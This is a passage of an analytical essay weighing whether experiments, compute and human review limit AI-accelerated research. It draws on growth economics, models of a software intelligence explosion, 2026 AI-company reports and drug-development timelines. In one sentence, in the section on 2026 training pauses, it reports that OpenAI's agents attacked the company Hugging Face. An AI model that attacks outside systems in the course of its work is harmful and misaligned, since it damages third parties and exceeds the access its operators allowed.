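More releases did not bring more use, either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The researchers cannot tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or users have not found the good ones yet.

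The study is also limited to public projects on GitHub, so it misses most software that companies write for their own use. Releases increased gradually after developers adopted the agents, and the researchers followed the developers for only 30 weeks, so some of the new code may have reached users after that. The researchers describe the elasticity as suggestive because real software production is more complicated than their model.

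The study supports the argument about experiments because it is good evidence that a large gain in one step can produce a smaller gain in the finished product. But the slow steps in software are mostly human work, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. A better AI might do that work too, but that kind of work could not make a cell divide sooner. The elasticity of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence about laboratories, where the scarce input is often physical.

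### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists have applied similar reasoning to whole countries. In the 1960s, William Baumol described a problem now called the cost disease. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where output per worker has grown enormously. Live music therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying it, they spend a growing share of their income on work that hardly gets more productive.

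The constant-elasticity function shows why this slows growth. Suppose an economy consists of two equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, and machines make one of them a hundred times more productive. Total output nearly doubles, but the automated task falls from half of all spending to about 1 per cent. Because its share is now so small, doubling its productivity raises total output by only another 0.5 per cent.

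Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They showed that if the elasticity of substitution between automated tasks and other tasks is below 1, automating some tasks completely raises output by only a finite amount, because the remaining tasks still limit output.

Charles Jones, in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026) ("AI and Our Economic Future"), uses weak links to argue that AI will probably transform the economy over decades. American income per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, despite the arrival of electricity, semiconductors and the internet. He thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Thirty years of 5 per cent growth would make people 4.3 times as rich, compared with 1.8 times at 2 per cent. Jones discloses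 that Anthropic approached him about a job when the paper was already in proof, and that he began paid work there at the end of June 2026.

He also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute whose model produces much faster growth under some assumptions. The paper calculates the effects of three possible paths for AI up to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. On the extreme path, it does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. The economists also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fitted the middle path, on which AI raises GDP by 8 per cent by 2030. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they show that even economists who take weak links seriously can get very different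 results, depending on how quickly they assume AI will take over the work.

### Machines that also run the experiments

Weak links limit growth only while some input stays scarce. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered the opposite case, an economy in which AI and robots can replace human labour in general. That would include the people who build laboratories and carry out experiments. They found it plausible that such an economy could grow about ten times faster than today's, but they did not think the evidence justified high confidence. They left several questions open, including physical bottlenecks in production and the strength of regulation.

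In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) explain how this works in a standard growth model. Normally, machines need workers, so adding only machines brings diminishing returns. If labour receives 60 per cent of income, doubling the machines but not the workforce raises output by only about 32 per cent. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output, and the economy can keep growing by using part of its output to build more machines.

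If machines replaced all workers, the economy's growth rate would depend on how much the machines produce compared with what they cost. Suppose the economy invests a quarter of its output and 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year. If machines produce a third of their own value annually, which is roughly the ratio in rich countries today, the economy grows by about 3 per cent a year. If they produce their full value, it grows by 20 per cent. Replacing all workers removes the cap on growth, but for growth to become explosive, machines also have to become much cheaper or more productive, perhaps because AI does the research that improves them.

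Although Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable expectation, and they have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. Faster growth, in their view, requires all of the following:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
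- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to make it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition is Baumol's cost disease again. Even if machines could do almost everything, people might spend most of their extra income on the few things machines could not provide. Erdil and Besiroglu's case is strongest if no such things remain, which is a demanding requirement. The disagreement is therefore more about how complete automation will be, and how soon, than about the mathematics.

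Explosive growth would not necessarily bring the technology Kurzweil predicts. An economy run by machines could double every few years by building more of the existing kinds of houses, power stations and computers. It could also build a thousand times as many laboratories and run more experiments at once, but steps that must happen in sequence would take just as long. A country could become ten times richer before anyone knew whether a brain implant stayed safe for ten years.

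### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin, an Australian economist who posts as John Q on the blog Crooked Timber, approached the question from the demand side. He opens *Singularity draft review* (2005) by noting that his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, though he could download many other books in minutes. Faster computers had not removed this slow step. One reader replied that the obstacle was legal, since a contract with a local publisher or a licensed download would have got him the book much sooner.

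Quiggin found Kurzweil's claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology unconvincing but took the exponential growth of computing seriously. If computers became a thousand times better in twenty years, he saw two possible results. People might use them for much the same things as before at almost no cost, and computing would gradually stop contributing to growth. Or digital methods might replace others in more and more industries, as had happened in photography and music, and those industries would then improve as quickly as computers. A few years of growth at 70 per cent a year, his estimate for digital communications, would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

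Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price halves ten times, to about a thousandth of its original level, people with an elasticity of 0.5 buy only 32 times as much computation, and their total spending falls by a factor of 32. At 1.5, they buy about 33,000 times as much and spend 32 times as much. Spending stays the same only at exactly 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because steady growth of around 3 per cent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1.

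He suggested one reason it might stay there. In many problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement may require multiplying computing power. Even exponentially cheaper computing would then bring only steady progress. Kurzweil's own remark that each new level of AI takes an exponential increase in computing is consistent with this.

The demand for computation is closely related to the elasticity of substitution in the production function for research. As thinking gets cheaper, a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on it if this elasticity is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1. Spending therefore gives a rough estimate of this elasticity, which is otherwise hard to measure. In 2005, Quiggin judged that the elasticity of demand was slightly above 1, because information technology was taking a larger share of investment but still drove only a small part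 of the economy.

Quiggin revived the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026) after reading a discussion of Moll and Imas's argument, and joked in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The following month, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he wrote that the elasticity had been close enough to 1 for decades to keep the industry's share of the economy broadly constant. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. If they don't, he expects AI to transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others largely unchanged, and investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but thinks nobody can be sure.

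The record of spending on computers can't settle the matter, because it mostly covers machines that could calculate, store and send information but could not do a scientist's thinking. AI that can do that thinking may replace inputs that earlier computers could not, which would raise the elasticity. Decades of spending on ordinary computers provide little evidence about whether AI can also replace the scientist's experiments.

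## Whether AI research itself has to wait for experiments

AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for biological processes such as cell division. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this kind of research, so AI research is the best test of claim (a), that experiments slow the growth of intelligence itself.

### Computing power as laboratory capacity

AI research is largely experimental because no theory reliably predicts how well a new design will work. A researcher with an idea for a better way to train a language model has to train one that way and measure the result. Each training run occupies chips for hours, weeks or months, so a company with twice as many chips can test twice as many ideas of the same size at once.

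Experiments take up most of the computing capacity used for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training runs of models it released and the other 90 per cent for experiments.

AI research also has steps that must happen one after another. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, though later adjustments such as fine-tuning are much quicker. If every generation of AI had to wait for a training run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year.

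Better software can shorten this wait, whereas a better drug design does not make cells work faster. Suppose each generation of AI finds improvements that cut the computing needed for training to a quarter. A company could use part of the gain to train a more capable model and the rest to finish in half the time. Successive runs would take three months, six weeks and three weeks, and the whole series would fit into six months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that efficiency gains could speed up training runs and experiments in this way. If the company instead put the whole gain into more capable models, each run would still take three months, so the serial time in AI research depends partly on how the company chooses to use the gain.

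### The software feedback loop

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all the research at an AI company while the stock of chips stayed the same. AI could still improve through better software, by which they mean training methods, data, the structure of the model and the programs that let it use tools. They call runaway improvement from software alone a software intelligence explosion. Holding the number of chips fixed isolates the effect of software, though in reality companies would also buy more chips, and AI might help design and build them.

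More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But the returns diminish, because researchers find the easy improvements first. For example, they can remove duplicated text from the training data only once.

The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest model, efficiency is proportional to that total raised to the power *r*. The loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

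Suppose *r* is 2. Total research then has to grow by 41 per cent to double efficiency, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The next doubling takes another 41 per cent of a larger total, so the amount of new research needed rises 1.41 times. But the chips now run twice as many AI researchers, so the second doubling takes only 71 per cent as long as the first. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months. In practice, some physical limit would stop the process first.

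If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for every doubling of efficiency, so the amount of new research needed also quadruples each time. The number of AI researchers only doubles, so AI keeps improving, but each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before: six months, a year, two years, four years.

The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace for language models. A large workforce of AI researchers would presumably complete the first doubling faster, which would shorten all the times in proportion.

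| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 1.3 years |

Forethought gives a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. It considers acceleration about as likely as not. At 1.2, a thousandfold gain would take about three years instead of five, so a loop can pass the threshold without at first looking much like an explosion.

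Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times more efficient at a fixed task each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an *r* of 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of staff, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

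Tadepalli also objects to treating the thinking in AI research as a single quantity. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates AI's efficiency from its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, research is still held back by the people doing the tasks AI cannot do, who, like Baumol's musicians, do not get faster. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

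Tadepalli estimates capability by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. In the central estimate, capability passes the test, with returns of 3.45 against the required 1. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, and knowing that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

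This model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips they would need for experiments. It suggests that the supply of thinking might grow fast enough for an explosion, but it does not test claim (a), which is about the supply of experiments.

### The computing bottleneck

If chips are scarce, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. They could learn more from each experiment for a while. But once they could no longer improve on that, each new idea would still take more experiments to find than the last, so progress would slow.

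Epoch AI has made a version of this objection using the constant-elasticity formula, with computing and thinking as the two inputs. It took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that with roughly this elasticity, even unlimited thinking would make AI software improve only about six times faster than today. Economists' estimates for other industries imply caps between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

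Davidson thinks these estimates have little bearing on AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by a thousand or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. The sample is small, but if the guess is roughly right, better thinking can get much more progress out of the same chips.

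He also replies that researchers need experiments rather than chips as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson suggests that researchers could extrapolate from smaller runs. If experiments a thousandth of the size of a leading model gave reliable answers, a company could run a thousand of them for the price of one at full size.

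He also points to the past ten years, when the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress does not need a constant number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress could continue with a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power grew enormously over the same decade.

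Some improvements also seem to be useful only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that methods for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over five years, that would be a gain of nearly 100 times in large models and less than 8 times in small ones. Researchers who relied on small experiments would have missed much of the benefit. This suggests that AI could discover better methods that wouldn't be worth using until more chips were available.

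AI could save computing power by choosing experiments better and stopping unpromising ones early. Anthropic reported tests in which its Claude models competed with human researchers at making research decisions. Models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time. This is an improvement in judgement, but it does not show how many experiments a better decision saves.

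Davidson considers a cap below 10 implausible and a cap below 30 rather unlikely, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He concludes that the bottleneck would probably not matter much until late in an explosion. With equal weights, a hundred times as much thinking makes progress 6 times faster if the cap is 32 and 10 times faster if there is no cap (an elasticity of exactly 1). With 100,000 times as much thinking, progress is 20 times faster with the cap and 316 times faster without it. So the cap does matter mainly in the later stages, as he says, if it really is as high as 32.

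He is a leading critic of the objection, but he gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software gains alone will improve AI training within a year as much as 100,000 times more computing power would. That would require software efficiency to double about every 22 days.

### How well researchers can replace computing

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies themselves. They begin by showing how much depends on it:

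- If the elasticity is above 1, AI can replace scarce computing with more thinking, and an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1.
- If it is exactly 1, only thinking's share of *r* counts.
- If it is below 1, software progress would explode only if it could do so with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Even in the middle case, the condition is hard to meet. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If thinking had a weight of one third, *r* would have to exceed 3, but they put the return on all research inputs together at about 1.

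Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They looked at how each company changed its mix of researchers and computing as the relative prices changed. The result depended on whether they treated the input alongside researchers as research computing or as the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research computing by the computing it used to train models.

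| Second input | Main estimate | Data since 2020 only | Different computing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 2.58 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.77 | −0.13 |

The first estimate means that computing and researchers can easily replace each other. The second is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the theory allows, and means that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

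The two specifications disagree because the price of computing fell while training runs grew. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies bought so much more of it that pay took a smaller share of their spending, as would happen if they could use computing in place of researchers. But each near-frontier experiment needed so much more computing than before that its price rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

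It is hard to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first specification, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. The first result also depends on how they measure prices. With different computing prices, the elasticity falls from 2.58, which implies no cap, to just below 1 (0.89), which implies a cap. Whitfill and Wu nonetheless call their estimates qualitatively similar across these checks.

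The second specification has a more basic problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing as its final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Because the assumed ratio never changes, the number of near-frontier experiments in the data never changes either, so the data cannot show how companies respond when that number changes.

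An experiment inside an AI company could give a much better answer. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of computing and staff time, then comparing their progress. If teams with more staff but no more computing made hardly any extra progress, computing would be the bottleneck. Because this would be expensive, they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. Another useful study would test new training methods on models of several sizes, to find out how often results from small models hold for large ones.

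### What AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic divided the work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

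A month earlier, Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two statements are consistent, because by Amdahl's law, research would go only 1.35 times faster if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest.

Anthropic's most visible bottleneck was also human. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote so much code that people could not review it quickly enough. Better AI might take over the reviewing, and a shortage of experiments might become noticeable only after that. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has considered whether shortages of energy and chips will slow AI down, but thinks it unlikely because it sees no sign of a slowdown so far. But the supply of chips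 has been growing rapidly, so the lack of a slowdown is weak evidence about what would happen if the supply were fixed.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In July, OpenAI had said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The increase shows that OpenAI finds these models useful, but it does not measure how much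 faster the research became.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to calculate whether the feedback between better AI and faster AI research can sustain itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Judging from past models, software has to become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise the index by one point. If efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, each one-point gain has to make researchers about 15 per cent more productive for the feedback to sustain itself. If the productivity gain is smaller, the feedback still helps but gradually fades unless people or chips are added.

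The best productivity figure available to Cunningham and colleagues came from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's measured benefit to programmers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. If research as a whole became less than twice as fast over the same 16 points, as Anthropic's risk report suggests, the gain would be less than 4.5 per cent per point. To meet the threshold throughout, research would have had to become about nine times faster.

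The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if everything else stayed the same. The engineers' fourfold gain would then be enough to sustain the feedback, though a twofold gain still would not. The calculation also averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each new point now adds more than earlier ones did. Their estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that the feedback was not yet sustaining itself in mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

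They also warn that a period of acceleration could be short. AI might be good at improving only some parts of the software. If code already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Progress would then speed up for a while and slow down again once only problems AI could not solve remained.

Others expect AI to take on much longer projects soon. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports on a September paper by more than 20 researchers, which tentatively extrapolates that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That would greatly ease the shortage of researchers, but AI would still have to divide the available chips among its experiments.

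### Lambert's sceptical case

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the language model Tülu 3, doubts that AI research can speed up as much as these models allow. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), he responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI research eventually becomes at least 100 times faster. Lambert thinks that would be possible only if the main obstacles were writing code and using chips efficiently. In his experience, research is messier because people look through data, develop hunches and start large training runs based on them.

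For example, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made Tülu 3 better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that a system could not have reached by steadily improving a score. Much of the work of improving models is finding or creating better data, and he saw little sign that language models could judge data quality better than people.

He also warns against reading too much into test scores. AI companies treat popular tests as targets and pay for training data that closely resembles them, so scores can rise faster than general ability. In their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with an index built from such tests, so a model might gain a point on the index without becoming any better at research.

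One reader replied to Lambert that *AI 2027* already accounts for how messy research is. *AI 2027* predicts that automated coding will make research only about five times faster, and the reader thought a threefold speedup more likely. The larger gains come later, from AI that is better than people at all of the research, including forming hunches and working on data. The disagreement is then mainly about whether and when such AI will exist. If it does, Lambert's objection becomes much weaker, though computing power will still be in short supply.

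Lambert expected that shortage to keep AI systems that do research tightly restricted, because no company would give them billions of dollars' worth of chips while its own staff were competing for capacity. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that companies have become more willing to give AI a share of that capacity. His broader prediction, that people and AI would do research together, still held at both OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026.

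AI companies also paused some training that year for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Because the companies chose to stop, these pauses are not evidence that experiments are a bottleneck. But they did delay research, and more capable AI could give companies more reasons to pause.

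## How long medicine takes to test an idea

Medicine is a good place to test claim (b), that experiments slow the progress intelligence can make. Drug companies record how long each stage of development takes, so we can estimate how much time they would save if thinking were instant.

### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then alter the compound until it is potent, stable and easy to absorb. Researchers then test it on animals for harmful effects. Phase I trials test its safety in a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test for signs that it works in patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, a regulator, such as the Food and Drug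 Administration (FDA) in the United States, decides whether to approve it.

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates for each stage. They did not divide the time by activity, so the last column of this table is only a rough guide.

| Stage | Time | Cost per candidate | Candidates that pass | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | $13.5 million | 51% | Thinking, making compounds, laboratory tests |
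| Animal safety tests | 1 year | $5 million | 69% | Waiting for biology, manufacture |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | $15 million | 54% | Recruitment, waiting for biology |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | $40 million | 34% | Recruitment, waiting for biology |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | $150 million | 70% | Recruitment, waiting for biology, manufacture |
| Review | 1.5 years | $40 million | 91% | Regulation |

The stages add up to 13.5 years. About 12 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, close to the 10 per cent given in a 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Fewer than 5 per cent of cancer drugs get through all three phases, and their trials take 10.8 years on average, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

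Trials seem to have become longer since 2010. Paul and colleagues allowed six and a half years for the three phases. European Medical Journal's *Pharma's innovation ROI* reports that large companies now take more than eight years to get from Phase I to an application for approval. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that total development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade.

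Estimates of the cost per approved drug vary mainly because they count different things. IntuitionLabs' *What It Actually Costs to Bring a Drug to Market* (2026) cites a US government study that put direct spending on a successful drug at $173 million. Including failed drugs raised the figure to $516 million, so failures account for about two-thirds of what companies spend. Adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raised it to $879 million.

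### If thinking took no time

If AI could do the whole first stage instantly, approval would take nine years instead of 13.5. That assumption is generous, because chemists spend much of the stage's four and a half years making and testing compounds.

AI could also save time on paperwork. The software company Certara, cited in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, says that finishing a trial report takes an average of 83 days after researchers close the trial's database. Instant reports on three trials would save about eight months. If the regulator also read the application instantly, that would save another year and a half and cut the total to 6.8 years, so even with both changes, approval would come only about twice as soon.

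The pass rate in Phase III is already 70 per cent, so it cannot double, but raising the Phase II rate from 34 to 68 per cent would double the number of approvals. Each successful drug would still take as long as before. How much sooner patients got a treatment would depend on whether researchers could test their ideas at the same time.

If ten companies each test a drug with a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. Doubling each drug's chance raises this to 89 per cent, but the trials and review still take eight years. Better odds save much more time if researchers must learn from each failure before designing the next drug. If each failure takes four years, the time needed for Phases I and II, an approved drug takes 44 years on average with a 10 per cent chance per attempt, and 24 years with a 20 per cent chance. Better ideas could therefore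 bring the treatment forward by 20 years, far more than finding the same ideas faster would.

The savings in money are more alike. On Paul and colleagues' figures, a company spends $873 million per approved drug, including failures. Making the discovery stage free would cut this by 25 per cent, and doubling the success rate in Phase II would cut it by 34 per cent. If the calculation also includes the return investors expect while they wait, the savings are 38 and 40 per cent.

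### Eroom's law

In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over 60 years, it fell about a hundredfold. This trend runs against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and they called it Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

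The tools for drug research improved enormously over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, and that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year by the end of the 1990s as in 1980. If medicine had become an information technology in Kurzweil's sense, these gains should have made new drugs cheaper.

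The 2012 paper gave four main causes:

- New drugs have to be better than the good, cheap drugs that already exist. The researchers called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new songs would sell badly if people never tired of the old ones and could get them for nothing.
- Regulators tighten their rules after a drug does harm and rarely loosen them again.
- Companies tried to solve problems by adding money and staff.
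- They overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve their chances in human trials.

Thinking faster would do little about the first cause. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell's chapter for the OECD, reports that the share of American prescriptions filled with cheap generic drugs rose from about a third in 1994 to over 90 per cent. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases that have resisted treatment for decades, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

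Eroom's law is about spending per drug, so it does not show that new drugs were arriving more slowly. The FDA approved 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, and the number has roughly doubled since. It approved 46 in 2025, half of them for rare diseases. Spending per drug is no longer rising as quickly as the law predicts, but Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall in new drugs per dollar and points out that each new drug now has fewer eligible patients.

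Profits have recovered too, mostly because of new drugs for obesity and diabetes. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) estimates that the 20 largest companies can expect a return of 7.0 per cent a year on their late-stage drugs, up from 1.2 per cent in 2022. Without the obesity and diabetes drugs, the return would be 2.9 per cent, so the recovery is weak evidence that research has become more efficient.

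### Better predictions or more candidates

Scannell thinks the drug industry's main problem is that its laboratory models poorly predict how drugs will work in people. These models are cells or animals that mimic a disease, and researchers test a drug on them before giving it to patients. The models that predicted well, such as infected animals for antibiotics, led to good drugs, after which companies had little commercial use for the models. Researchers were left with the diseases for which they had poor models.

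A simple version of Scannell and Bosley's mathematics shows why this matters so much. Suppose researchers test *N* candidates in a model and choose the one with the highest score. If the scores and the effects in patients follow bell curves, the expected effect of the chosen drug is

expected effect = *ρ* × *m*(*N*)

The effect is measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. *ρ* is the correlation between the model's scores and the results in patients, and *m*(*N*) is the average highest value among *N* random draws from a bell curve, which is 3.24 for a thousand draws and 3.85 for ten thousand.

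With a correlation of 0.4, testing a thousand candidates gives an expected effect of 1.30. Testing ten thousand raises it to 1.54, while testing a thousand with a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.62. Scannell and Bosley found in a fuller model that raising the correlation by 0.1 could offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. They also warn that nobody can measure the correlation precisely in advance, because researchers cannot give thousands of candidates to patients and see which work.

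So AI would help far more by predicting which drugs work than by designing more of them. Scannell expected its effect to be modest in the near term because the data on poorly treated diseases are unreliable, and a program trained on bad models of a disease will reproduce their errors. An AI that reasoned much better might notice some of those errors, but correcting them would require new measurements. There is some evidence that better data can raise success rates. Genetic tests have made it easier to build accurate models of rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and Scannell thinks this explains much of the rise in drug approvals since 2010.

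### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, has tested how much speeding up discovery helps. Its drug rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and another program designed the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper describing this work, reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate for animal safety tests.

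Insilico Medicine (2026) says that the same step usually takes two and a half to four years, and that its own projects now take 12 to 18 months on average. That saves between one and three years out of 13 or 14. The company is reporting its own speed, and its projects may have been easier than the typical one, but even the largest saving leaves most of the wait.

The Phase IIa trial had 71 patients in four groups, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. It also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. Patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20.3.

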